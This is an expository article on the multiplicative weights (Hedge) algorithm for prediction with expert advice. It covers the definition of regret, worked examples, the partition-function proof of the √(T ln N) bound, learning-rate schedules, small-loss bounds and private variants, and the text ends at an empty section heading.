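# Multiplicative weights and no-regret learning: how the method keeps up with the best fixed strategy, and what a very large strategy set costs

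## The repeated decision problem and how regret is measured

The multiplicative weights method is an algorithm for choosing repeatedly from a fixed list of options without knowing in advance which will do well. It keeps a weight for each option. After each round, it shrinks each weight by a factor that depends on how badly that option just did, then picks its next option at random with probability proportional to weight. Researchers in machine learning, optimization and game theory discovered it independently, so it has several names, including Hedge, exponential weights and weighted majority. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, argue that algorithms courses should teach it alongside divide and conquer.

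With $N$ options and $T$ rounds, the expected total loss of multiplicative weights exceeds that of the best single option by at most about $\sqrt{T \ln N}$. This holds wherever the losses come from, even if an opponent picks them to hurt the method. However, the method must store one weight per option. A computer can easily store a thousand weights, but not one for every route through a large road network.

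### The game, round by round

Theorists call this setting *prediction with expert advice* and the options *experts*. An expert can be a forecaster, a computer program or simply a fixed action. In a game, the experts are a player's *pure strategies*. Round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The learner chooses a probability distribution $p_t$ over the $N$ experts, also called a *mixed strategy*.
2. An opponent, which may just be nature, sets a loss $\ell_t(i)$ between 0 and 1 for every expert $i$.
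3. The learner sees all $N$ losses and pays the expected loss $p_t \cdot \ell_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\,\ell_t(i)$.

In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour use the example of driving to work, where the experts are routes and the loss is the time the chosen route took that day. The distribution $p_t$ can also be a division of money instead of a lottery, and the mathematics is the same. In *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1997) start from a gambler who has given up on picking horses and splits a fixed stake among several friends, who bet it. Here $p_t \cdot \ell_t$ is the gambler's actual loss rather than an expected loss, because the split involves no chance.

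Freund and Schapire let the opponent see $p_t$ before setting the losses. If the learner draws one expert from $p_t$, only the result of the draw is hidden from the opponent.

### Regret

*Regret* is the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single expert, picked with hindsight:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \cdot \ell_t \;-\; \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(i).$$

Suppose an opponent plays rock 50 times, paper 30 times and scissors 20 times in a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors, and the learner's loss is 1 for losing a round and ½ for a tie. Always playing rock would have given a total loss of 55, always paper 35 and always scissors 60. A learner who chose evenly at random among the three each round has an expected loss of 50. Its regret is 15, the difference between its loss and that of always playing paper, even if it did not know the opponent's habits.

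A learner has *no regret*, in the technical sense, if regret per round vanishes as the game gets longer. *Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (2022) states the condition as

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\,\sup_{\text{opponents}} R_T = 0 .$$

The supremum makes the condition demanding, because the learner has to cope with the worst opponent for each length of game. Against a particular opponent, regret can be negative, since a learner that switches experts at the right times can beat every fixed one. A no-regret learner can still have a large loss if even the best expert does badly.

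Regret compares the learner with the best fixed expert, rather than the best expert in each round, because no learner can approach the harder benchmark, so it would not separate good methods from bad ones. Blum and Mansour prove this with an opponent that, in every round, gives loss 0 to the expert with the lowest probability and loss 1 to all the others. That lowest probability is at most $1/N$, so the learner loses at least $1 - 1/N$ in every round, while the sequence of best choices loses nothing. After $T$ rounds, the gap is at least $T(1-1/N)$ for any learner.

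The fixed benchmark also has a statistical motivation, which Orabona (2019) gives in *Online Learning*. If the data were independent draws from one unknown distribution, the best policy would be a single fixed choice, and the natural measure of a learner would be its excess loss over that choice. Regret is the same measure without the assumption about the data. Orabona grants that a single competitor is no longer clearly the right one when the data are arbitrary. Other benchmarks allow a limited number of switches. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, divide the sequence into $s$ segments, each with its own best expert, and show that the number of mistakes a variant of their algorithm makes is at most a constant times the sum of $s \log N$ and those experts' total mistakes. Each allowed switch adds about $\log N$ to the bound, so the comparison is useful only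 when there are few switches.

### Following the leader

The obvious method, *follow-the-leader*, is to play whichever expert has the smallest total loss so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) gives a two-expert sequence on which this method performs very badly.

| Round | Totals before the round | Leader | Loss of expert 1 | Loss of expert 2 | Learner's loss |
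|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | tie | ½ | 0 | ¼ |
| 2 | ½, 0 | expert 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | ½, 1 | expert 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1½, 1 | expert 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1½, 2 | expert 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The half-point in round 1 keeps the two experts from ever tying, and from then on the leader always loses in the next round. After 1,000 rounds the learner has lost 999¼ and expert 1 has lost 499½, so regret is about $T/2$.

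Follow-the-leader can also have low regret. When De Rooij and colleagues ran it on a sequence whose first loss pair was (1, 0) instead of (½, 0), with nearly the same alternation afterwards, its total regret was ½. A lemma that Orabona credits to the statistician James Hannan explains the difference. It shows that a learner who could play, in each round, the expert that leads *after* that round's losses are counted would never do worse than the best fixed expert. So the real rule's regret is at most the sum, over rounds, of the old leader's loss minus the new leader's loss. Each term in the sum is zero when the leader stays the same and at most 1 when it changes. Regret is therefore no more than the number of changes of leader, counting the first pick as one.

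When losses are independent and identically distributed and one expert is better on average than the rest, the lead almost surely changes only finitely often, and follow-the-leader's regret stays bounded. It does badly only when the lead keeps changing and each change brings a large loss. In a companion example from Orabona, the task is to guess a number between 0 and 1 under squared loss. The best past guess is a running average that moves by only about $1/t$ in round $t$, and follow-the-leader has regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$ against any opponent. With $N$ separate experts, it can do badly because it moves all of its weight from one expert to another at once.

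### Why the learner has to spread its bets

The same trap works on every deterministic rule that puts all its weight on one expert per round. In Blum and Mansour's argument, the opponent works out the learner's next pick, gives that expert loss 1 and gives every other expert loss 0. The learner's total loss after $T$ rounds is therefore $T$. Each expert's total loss equals the number of times the learner picked it, and at least one of the $N$ experts was picked at most $T/N$ times, so the best expert's loss is at most $T/N$. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the learner loses 1,000 and the best expert loses at most 100.

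The learner does less badly when the experts forecast yes or no and it hears the forecasts before answering. A plain majority vote still fails, as Arora, Hazan and Kale point out, because the majority may be wrong every day. A vote weighted by past performance makes roughly twice as many mistakes as the best expert, plus a term logarithmic in $N$. No deterministic rule can guarantee a factor below two. Suppose one of two experts always says yes and the other always says no. The opponent can make the learner wrong every day, while one of the experts is wrong on at most half the days. Littlestone and Warmuth removed the factor of two by having the learner answer at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

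Randomness alone is not enough, though. The follow-the-leader rule in the table above already splits its weight evenly among tied leaders, but that sequence has only one tie. Blum and Mansour show that with losses of 0 or 1, this even split reduces the learner's loss from about $N$ times the best expert's to about $1 + \ln N$ times, which is still a multiple of the best expert's loss. The rule also gives no weight to an expert whose loss is just one higher than the leader's. Blum and Mansour conclude that an expert's probability should decrease gradually as it falls further behind the leader, and multiplicative weights does this.

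### Who sets the losses, and what the learner sees

*Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) gives the usual definitions of two kinds of opponent. An *oblivious* opponent fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance, while an *adaptive* one chooses each round's losses after seeing which experts the learner picked before. For example, the weather is oblivious to a forecaster's predictions, but a rival in a market can respond to a company's past decisions.

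The guarantee for multiplicative weights holds whether the opponent fixes the losses in advance or reacts to the learner's choices, since the proof assumes nothing about how the losses arise. But against an opponent who reacts, low regret may not mean that the learner chose well. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, describe an opponent who watches only the learner's first pick. If that pick is a certain expert $y$, every expert loses 1 in every later round; otherwise no expert ever loses anything. All experts have the same loss in each round, so regret is exactly zero. Yet a learner who starts with $y$ loses 1 in every later round, and would have lost nothing by always playing another expert. Regret doesn't capture this because it is computed from the losses that occurred, even though a different first pick would have changed them.

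*Policy regret*, proposed as a replacement for ordinary regret, compares the learner's loss with what a fixed expert would have lost had the learner actually played it from the start. It is a better measure, but for any learner there is an adaptive opponent who makes policy regret grow in proportion to $T$. If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, a learner who holds each choice for a block of rounds can bring policy regret down to order $T^{2/3}$. Ordinary regret remains the standard measure, and it has its plain meaning when the opponent is oblivious.

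The other distinction is what the learner sees in step 3 of the protocol. With *full feedback* it sees every expert's loss, while with *bandit feedback*, named after slot machines, it sees only the loss of the expert it chose. The driver, for example, knows how long today's route took but never learns about the others. Basic multiplicative weights needs full feedback because it updates every weight in every round. Exp3 adapts the method to bandit feedback by estimating the losses it did not see, and Arora, Dekel and Tewari cite a regret bound for it of order $\sqrt{T N \ln N}$. The full-feedback bound is of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, so with a thousand experts the bandit bound is about thirty times larger.

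### Where the idea came from

The notion of regret began in statistics, where it applied to single decisions. Orabona traces it to a 1951 article by Leonard Savage. John Milnor apparently suggested the name, which Savage disliked as "charged with emotion".

In 1951 George Brown proposed *fictitious play* for repeated games, in which each player makes the best reply to the record of the opponent's past moves. Julia Robinson proved the same year that the procedure converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, as Hazan and Koren (2015) recount in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*. For a single player facing an arbitrary opponent, fictitious play is the same as follow-the-leader and has the same defect. A thesis by Li on repeated matching pennies confirms that making the best reply to past moves fails on some sequences.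 In 1957 Hannan fixed this by adding random noise to the record before replying to it, which makes it harder to predict when one leader will replace another. The average regret of his strategy goes to zero.

David Blackwell had reached a similar result by a different approach. In his 1956 paper on vector payoffs, he studied when a player can steer the long-run average of a list of payoffs into a chosen region. If the list holds the regret against each expert, and the region is the set where no entry is positive, then a strategy that steers the average into the region is a no-regret strategy.

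Hardly anyone noticed Hannan's result for decades. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, attribute this partly to a cryptic style of writing. They list papers from 1992 and 1993 in which researchers unknowingly reinvented Hannan's strategy, including one on selecting forecasters.

Computer scientists came to the problem from learning theory, starting with the halving algorithm, which takes a majority vote among the experts that have never been wrong. The algorithm makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes if one expert is perfect, but otherwise it eventually eliminates every expert. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm, first published in 1989, cuts a mistaken expert's weight by a constant factor instead of to zero, so a single error doesn't eliminate an expert. Vladimir Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) gave a construction that includes both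 weighted majority and Bayes' rule as special cases.

Freund and Schapire presented Hedge in 1995 and published the full paper in 1997. They extended the weighted majority update from yes-or-no prediction to any bounded loss. Their rule multiplies each weight by $\beta^{\text{loss}}$ for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Setting $\beta = e^{-\eta}$, where $\eta > 0$ is the *learning rate*, gives the exponential form that is now standard.

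## The update rule and why it keeps up with the best expert

The exponential form of multiplicative weights starts every expert $i$ with weight $w_1(i) = 1$ and has one parameter, the learning rate $\eta > 0$. Each round $t$ has three steps.

1. The learner adds up the weights, $W_t = \sum_i w_t(i)$, and gives expert $i$ the probability $p_t(i) = w_t(i)/W_t$.
2. The opponent sets the losses, and the learner pays $p_t \cdot \ell_t$.
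3. The learner updates every weight: $w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_t(i)}$.

The sum $W_t$ is the *partition function*, a term from statistical physics. Because exponents add, an expert's weight depends only on its total loss so far. If $L_{t-1}(i)$ is that total before round $t$, then

$$p_t(i) = \frac{e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(i)}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_{t-1}(j)}} .$$

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the experts' total losses, so the order in which the losses arrived doesn't matter, and neither does adding the same amount to every expert's loss in a round. With $\eta = 0.1$, an expert whose total loss is 10 above the leader's has 37% of the leader's probability, and one that is 50 behind has 0.7%. Follow-the-leader would give both experts zero probability. The rule approaches follow-the-leader as $\eta$ goes to infinity, while at $\eta = 0$ the learner never learns,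 as *From Many Models, One* (2025), a paper on combining macroeconomic forecasts, points out.

Other decreasing functions work too. *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) analyzes a rule that weights each expert by a power of the learner's regret towards it, counting negative regret as zero. With a well-chosen power, the regret bound also depends on $N$ only through its logarithm, but the constant is larger. For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 590, against 186 for exponential weights. The learner must also keep track of its own past losses, which exponential weights doesn't require.

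### The proof

The proof tracks the partition function, which starts at $W_1 = N$ and falls whenever an expert incurs a loss. Let $L^*$ be the best expert's total loss over all $T$ rounds and $\hat L$ the learner's total expected loss.

The best expert ends with weight $e^{-\eta L^*}$. All the other weights are positive, so

$$W_{T+1} \ge e^{-\eta L^*}.$$

For a limit in the other direction, divide the sum after a round by the sum before it:

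$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i p_t(i)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_t(i)} .$$

The right-hand side is the average of $e^{-\eta X}$, where $X$ is the loss of an expert drawn from $p_t$. The average of $X$ itself is the learner's loss. If the exponential were a straight line, the ratio would be exactly $e^{-\eta\, p_t \cdot \ell_t}$, but the exponential curves upwards, so the ratio is a little larger. *Hoeffding's lemma* limits how much larger. For a random quantity $X$ between $a$ and $b$ and any number $s$,

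$$\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{sX}\right] \le s\,\mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{s^2 (b-a)^2}{8} .$$

The bound follows from Taylor's theorem, applied to the left-hand side as a function of $s$. At $s = 0$ its value is 0 and its slope is $\mathbb{E}[X]$. Its second derivative at any $s$ is the variance of $X$ under the distribution obtained by multiplying the probability of each value $x$ by $e^{sx}$ and rescaling. That variance is at most $(b-a)^2/4$, because $X$ is never further than $(b-a)/2$ from the midpoint of the interval from $a$ to $b$. The second-order term is therefore at most $s^2(b-a)^2/8$.

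With $s = -\eta$ and losses between 0 and 1, the lemma gives

$$\ln \frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \le -\eta\, p_t \cdot \ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8} .$$

So the more the learner loses in a round, the more the partition function must fall. Adding up all $T$ rounds gives $\ln W_{T+1} \le \ln N - \eta \hat L + \eta^2 T/8$. The best expert's weight gives $\ln W_{T+1} \ge -\eta L^*$. Putting these together and dividing by $\eta$,

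$$\hat L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8} .$$

The right-hand side is smallest when its two terms are equal, at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, and there

$$R_T \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} .$$

Hoeffding's lemma improves this result by a factor of two. The simpler inequality $e^{-x} \le 1 - x + x^2/2$, for positive $x$, would give $\eta^2/2$ in place of $\eta^2/8$. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses that weaker constant in its main text and obtains $\sqrt{2T\ln N}$.

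### Four rounds by hand

Take three experts A, B and C, and let $\eta = \ln 2$, so that a loss of 1 halves a weight.

| Round | Weights of A, B, C | Sum | Probabilities | Losses | Learner's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1, ½, ½ | 2 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | ½, ½, ¼ | 1¼ | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 1 | ½, ¼, ¼ | 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |
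| End | ½, ⅛, ⅛ | ¾ | | | |

The learner's total loss is about 2.32. Expert A lost 1, and B and C lost 3 each, so the regret against A, the best expert, is about 1.32. The regret bound is $\ln 3/\ln 2 + (4 \ln 2)/8$, or about 1.93.

Nearly all of the difference between 1.32 and 1.93 comes from the step of the proof that replaces the final sum of the weights with A's weight alone. The sum is 0.75 and A's weight is 0.5, so the bound ignores the 0.25 that B and C still hold between them. The earlier step, which applies Hoeffding's lemma four times, loses very little, because it shows that the final sum is at most 0.766.

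That step makes the bound looser than necessary when several experts do well. If $k$ experts each have a total loss of at most $L$, the final sum is at least $k e^{-\eta L}$, and the learner's regret relative to $L$ is at most $\ln(N/k)/\eta + \eta T/8$. With 10,000 good experts among a million, the logarithm is 4.6 instead of 13.8. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) uses the term "quantile regret" for this type of guarantee. The best learning rate depends on $k$, which the learner usually doesn't know.

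The learner can also choose unequal starting weights. Freund and Schapire allow any starting distribution and describe it as a prior over the strategies. The proof still works with $\ln(1/w_1(i))$ in place of $\ln N$, so a learner who suspects that expert $i$ is good can give it more weight, which lowers the regret bound against that expert and raises it against the others. The list of experts can even be infinite, provided the starting weights have a finite sum. Littlestone and Warmuth consider giving the $i$th expert the weight $1/(i(i+1))$, which makes the weights add up to 1. For the expert in place 1,000, $\ln(1/w_1(i))$ is then $\ln(1{,}001{,}000) \approx 13.8$, about the same as for one of a million equally weighted experts. Because a learner can't store infinitely many weights, their practical version keeps only the first part of the list active and extends it as mistakes add up.

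### What the two terms measure

The term $\ln N/\eta$ is the loss the learner incurs while finding the good expert. Suppose that one expert never loses and the other $N-1$ lose 1 in every round. After $t$ rounds the bad experts have a combined weight of $(N-1)e^{-\eta t}$, which stays above the good expert's weight of 1 until $t = \ln(N-1)/\eta$. With 1,000 experts and the best rate for 10,000 rounds, about 0.074, this takes 93 rounds. The learner's total loss on this sequence is also about 93, almost exactly $\ln N/\eta$, so the learner can actually incur the loss that this term describes. A smaller rate would make the search longer. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge in Combinatorial Settings* (2025) proves a similar result for problems in which each strategy is a combination of items. The losses in its construction are the same in every round, yet Hedge with too small a rate incurs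 a constant amount of regret per round during an initial period.

The term $\eta T/8$ bounds the extra loss that comes from reacting to recent results. This extra loss is at most $\eta/8$ in any one round, and it comes close to that only when about half of the weight is on experts that lose 1 and the other half on experts that lose 0. It is almost zero when all the experts with appreciable weight lose the same amount. With a large $\eta$, the learner shifts quickly to whichever expert has just done well, and an opponent can exploit that round after round, as it can against follow-the-leader.

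| Experts | Best learning rate, $T = 10{,}000$ | Regret bound | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.043 | 107 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.074 | 186 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.105 | 263 | 0.026 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.129 | 322 | 0.032 |

Going from a thousand experts to a million multiplies the bound by $\sqrt 2$, since the logarithm of the number of experts doubles. Quadrupling the number of rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on regret per round. If losses run from 0 to $M$ instead of from 0 to 1, the learner can divide them by $M$ before updating, and the regret bound is $M$ times as large.

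### Why the source of the losses does not matter

The guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees $p_t$ before setting the losses, because Hoeffding's lemma applies to any losses between 0 and 1. The only randomness comes from the learner's own distribution.

Mathematicians use this freedom to choose the losses themselves. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses multiplicative weights in a proof about recovering the labels of a whole dataset from a few of its examples. A multi-agent AI system at Google found the proof. The experts are classifiers, and a data point gives loss 1 to each classifier that mislabels it. Each round, the procedure picks the data point for which the most weight is on classifiers that mislabel it. An earlier part of the proof ensures that some fixed mixture of the classifiers mislabels each point with probability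 at most ¼, so at least one classifier has an average loss of at most ¼ on any sequence of points. The regret bound adds at most $\sqrt{\ln N/(2T)}$ per round, so the learner's average loss is below ½ once $T$ exceeds $8 \ln N$. Since the procedure always picked the worst point, the learner's average loss on any other point over the same rounds would have been no higher. A vote with the weights averaged over the rounds therefore labels the entire dataset correctly.

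The bound so far concerns the expected loss $p_t \cdot \ell_t$. A learner who draws one expert per round pays that expert's loss, which will be higher or lower by luck. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) gives the corresponding guarantee: with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the loss actually paid exceeds the best expert's by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}} .$$

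Each deviation from expectation has mean zero and a range of 1, so over $T$ rounds their sum is of order $\sqrt T$. With 1,000 experts and a one-in-a-thousand chance that the regret bound fails, its two terms are equal and add up to less than 372 over 10,000 rounds.

### Voting, and the factor of two

The sum-of-weights argument also works for Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority vote, which multiplies the weight of every mistaken expert by some $\beta < 1$. When the learner is wrong, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so the sum falls to at most $(1+\beta)/2$ of what it was. After $M$ mistakes by the learner, the sum is at most $N\left(\frac{1+\beta}{2}\right)^M$. If the best expert made $m$ mistakes, the sum is at least $\beta^m$. Hence

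$$M \le \frac{\ln N + m \ln(1/\beta)}{\ln \frac{2}{1+\beta}} .$$

With $\beta = ½$, this comes to $2.41\,(m + \log_2 N)$. Arora and colleagues write $\beta = 1 - \eta$ and get the more readable $2(1+\eta)m + 2\ln N/\eta$, for $\eta$ up to ½. Reducing $\eta$ brings the multiple of $m$ closer to 2 but increases the logarithmic term. As the last section showed, no deterministic rule can guarantee a multiple smaller than 2.

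Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, explains where the factor comes from. The worst case for the vote is a round in which slightly more than half of the weight is wrong. The learner then makes a full mistake, but with $\beta = ½$ the total weight drops by only a quarter. A learner who answers at random, in proportion to the weights, has about an even chance of being right in that same round, so it pays about half a mistake for the same drop in weight. In general, if a fraction $F$ of the weight is wrong, the randomized learner's expected mistake is $F$ and the sum shrinks by the factor $1 - (1-\beta)F$. The learner's loss is now tied to the fall in weight in every round, and the bound becomes

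$$M \le \frac{m \ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{1-\beta} ,$$

which is $1.39m + 2\ln N$ for $\beta = ½$ and $1.15m + 4 \ln N$ for $\beta = ¾$. The multiple of $m$ approaches 1 as $\beta$ does.

Suppose there are 1,000 experts and the best of them makes 1,000 mistakes. With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound of Arora and colleagues for the vote is about 2,332 mistakes. The best comparable bound for the randomized learner, derived below, is about 1,124. In practice the vote may do much better than its bound. In the four rounds worked out above, if a loss of 1 means a wrong forecast, the vote is wrong in rounds 1 and 2, right in round 3 and tied in round 4. It therefore makes two or three mistakes, while the randomized learner's expected number of mistakes is 2.32.

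Drawing an expert also has practical advantages, as Blum mentions. It works even when the experts' suggestions can't be averaged or put to a vote, as with routes or programs. To act, the learner needs to consult only the expert it drew, but it must still find out how all the others did before updating the weights.

### The linear factor

Arora and colleagues build their survey on a slightly different update,

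$$w_{t+1}(i) = w_t(i)\,\bigl(1 - \eta\, \ell_t(i)\bigr) ,$$

with $\eta$ at most ½ and losses between $-1$ and 1, where a negative loss is a gain. When every loss is 0 or 1, this is the exponential rule with a relabelled learning rate: a linear rate of ½ and an exponential rate of $\ln 2$ both halve the weight of an expert that loses 1. The rules part ways on fractional losses. At those rates, a loss of ½ multiplies the weight by 0.75 under the linear rule and by 0.71 under the exponential one.

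The linear factor moves the approximation to a different place in the proof. The partition function now changes by exactly the factor $1 - \eta\, p_t \cdot \ell_t$, which is at most $e^{-\eta\, p_t\cdot \ell_t}$, so Hoeffding's lemma is unnecessary. On the other hand, the best expert's weight is a product of terms $1 - \eta \ell$ and is smaller than $e^{-\eta L^*}$. For every expert $i$, Arora and colleagues obtain

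$$\hat L \le \sum_t \ell_t(i) + \eta \sum_t |\ell_t(i)| + \frac{\ln N}{\eta} .$$

For the exponential rule with the same range of losses, Arora and colleagues give a bound whose middle term is $\eta \sum_t p_t \cdot \ell_t^2$, where each loss is squared. That term depends on the losses of the experts the learner put weight on. The middle term for the linear rule depends only on the comparison expert, and they need this stronger form for some of their applications. For losses between 0 and 1 and no further information, the exponential rule has the better constant. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the linear bound above gives $2\sqrt{T \ln N}$, or 526, in the worst case, compared with 186 for the exponential rule.

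Freund and Schapire had already noticed that one proof covers both rules and everything between them. For losses between 0 and 1, they allow any factor that lies between $\beta^{\ell}$ and $1 - (1-\beta)\ell$. The exponential rule is the lower edge of this range and the linear rule the upper edge, and the bound on the learner's loss is the same throughout:

$$\hat L \le \frac{L^* \ln(1/\beta) + \ln N}{1-\beta} .$$

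### Choosing the learning rate when T is unknown

The best rate, $\sqrt{8 \ln N/T}$, requires the learner to know how long the game will last. A moderately wrong guess does little harm. If the learner tunes for $T'$ rounds and the game lasts $T$, the bound is the ideal one multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{T'}{T}} + \sqrt{\frac{T}{T'}}\right) .$$

A guess of the game's length that is four times too long or too short raises the regret bound by 25%, and one that is off by a factor of 100 makes the bound five times as large. But no fixed learning rate works for a game without end, because the term $\eta T/8$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the guarantee on regret per round never falls below $\eta/8$.

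One remedy is for the learner to play in periods of one round, then two, then four, and so on, resetting all the weights and tuning $\eta$ to the period's length at the start of each. Its total regret is at most the sum of its regrets in the separate periods, since the best expert for a period does at least as well there as the best expert overall. Each period's bound is $\sqrt 2$ times the previous one, so the bounds sum to at most $\sqrt 2/(\sqrt 2 - 1)$, or about 3.41, times the bound for a known horizon. This *doubling trick* is easy to analyze and works for many algorithms, but the learner discards everything it has learned at the end of each period.

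The alternative is to lower the rate a little in every round. The learner computes each weight afresh as $e^{-\eta_t L_{t-1}(i)}$, with the current rate $\eta_t$ applied to the whole past. This complicates the proof, because the partition function now changes between rounds for a reason unrelated to any loss. Chernov (2010), in *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi*, has a short way round the problem. Changing the rate from $\eta_{t-1}$ to $\eta_t$ amounts to raising every weight to the power $\eta_t/\eta_{t-1}$, which is at most 1. The average of such powers is never more than the same power of the average. So if a suitably normalized average of the weights starts at 1, neither the losses nor the change of rate can push it above 1. Chernov's result for any non-increasing sequence of rates is

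$$R_T \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta_T} + \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t ,$$

which reduces to the earlier bound when the rates are all the same. With $\eta_t = 2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$, the regret is at most $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ after every round $T$, whenever the game happens to stop. Mourtada and Gaïffas (2018), in *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime*, set out the same schedule beside the fixed rate and the restarts. All three have regret of order $\sqrt{T \ln N}$, and the price of not knowing $T$ is only a constant factor.

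| Method | Regret bound | With $N = 1{,}000$, $T = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate, $T$ known | $\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ | 186 |
| Decreasing rate $2\sqrt{\ln N/t}$ (Chernov) | $\sqrt{T \ln N}$ | 263 |
| Decreasing rate $\sqrt{8\ln N/t}$ (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi) | $2\sqrt{T\ln N/2} + \sqrt{\ln N/8}$ | 373 |
| Restarts with doubled horizon | $3.41\sqrt{T \ln N/2}$ | 635 |

### When the best expert loses little

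A regret of order $\sqrt T$ is a weak guarantee when the best expert loses very little. Li and Ye (2026), in *Private Online Prediction from Experts with Small Losses*, give the example of a best expert whose total loss is $T^{1/4}$. Over 10,000 rounds that expert loses 10, while a learner with a regret of $\sqrt T = 100$ loses about ten times as much.

The same algorithm does much better with a larger learning rate, and the proof needs only one change. In place of Hoeffding's lemma, use the fact that the curve $e^{-\eta x}$ lies below the straight line joining its values at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. This gives

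$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} \le 1 - (1 - e^{-\eta})\, p_t\cdot \ell_t \le e^{-(1-e^{-\eta})\, p_t \cdot \ell_t} ,$$

with no term that accumulates in rounds where the learner loses nothing. Comparing with the best expert's weight as before,

$$\hat L \le \frac{\eta L^* + \ln N}{1 - e^{-\eta}} .$$

This is the bound of Freund and Schapire with $\beta = e^{-\eta}$. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that the choice $\eta = \ln\bigl(1 + \sqrt{2 \ln N/L^*}\bigr)$ turns it into

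$$R_T \le \sqrt{2 L^* \ln N} + \ln N .$$

The new bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With 1,000 experts and a best expert that loses 100, the regret is at most about 44. As the best expert's loss approaches zero, the bound approaches $\ln N$, or about 7. For a game of 10,000 rounds, the new bound is smaller than the 186 from Hoeffding's lemma when the best expert loses less than about 2,300. Above that, the bound from Hoeffding's lemma is smaller.

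However, the learner does not know $L^*$ until the game is over. Setting $\eta = 1$ guarantees a total loss of at most $1.58\,(L^* + \ln N)$, which is good if $L^*$ is tiny but poor if it is in the thousands. Alternatively, the learner can adjust $\eta$ during the game according to the loss of the best expert so far. According to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, this doubles the leading term of the regret bound.

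AdaHedge, the algorithm of de Rooij and colleagues, sets its learning rate from the gaps so far between the learner's loss and the *mix loss*. The mix loss of a round is $\frac{1}{\eta}\ln(W_t/W_{t+1})$, the fall in the logarithm of the partition function, converted into units of loss. The learner's loss is never below the mix loss, and by Hoeffding's lemma it exceeds the mix loss by at most $\eta/8$. For a fixed rate, regret is at most $\ln N/\eta$ plus the sum of the gaps, which is at most $\eta T/8$ and can be smaller. AdaHedge's rate in round $t$ is $\ln N$ divided by the sum of the gaps so far. *From Many Models, One* explains how this keeps the two parts of the regret bound in balance. Before any gap has appeared, the rate is infinite and the learner follows the leader. Since the sum of the gaps never decreases, the rate never rises.

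When $\eta$ is small, the gap in a round is roughly $\eta/2$ times the variance of the experts' losses under $p_t$. This suggests replacing $T$ in the regret bound with a sum of variances or squared losses. Bounds that do this are called *second-order*, and those that use $L^*$ are called *first-order*. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* describes second-order bounds as stronger and reports a long debate over whether the variance should refer to the learner's mixture or to the comparison expert. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give an example of a bound that uses the comparison expert. Their linear-factor rule for payoffs has regret of at most $2\sqrt{Q^* \ln N}$ plus a term in $\ln N$, where $Q^*$ is the sum of the best expert's squared payoffs, but $Q^*$ must be known beforehand.

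Raising the learning rate can weaken privacy, which regret does not measure. Li and Ye study learners whose choices must not reveal much about any single round's losses, which might come from somebody's medical or financial records. One draw from multiplicative weights meets the usual standard, differential privacy, with a leakage parameter of $2\eta$, so the large rates that suit a small $L^*$ leak the most. Their learner therefore draws less often. It stays with one expert until that expert has accumulated enough loss and only then considers a new draw. With fewer draws, each one can use a larger $\eta$. Against an opponent who fixes the losses in advance, its regret is of order $\sqrt{L^*}$, up to logarithmic factors and the privacy parameter. Li and Ye prove that no private learner can do this against an adaptive opponent. With at least $2T$ experts, its regret must be of order $\sqrt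 T$, up to a logarithmic factor, even if one expert never incurs a loss.

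## Other routes to exponential weights

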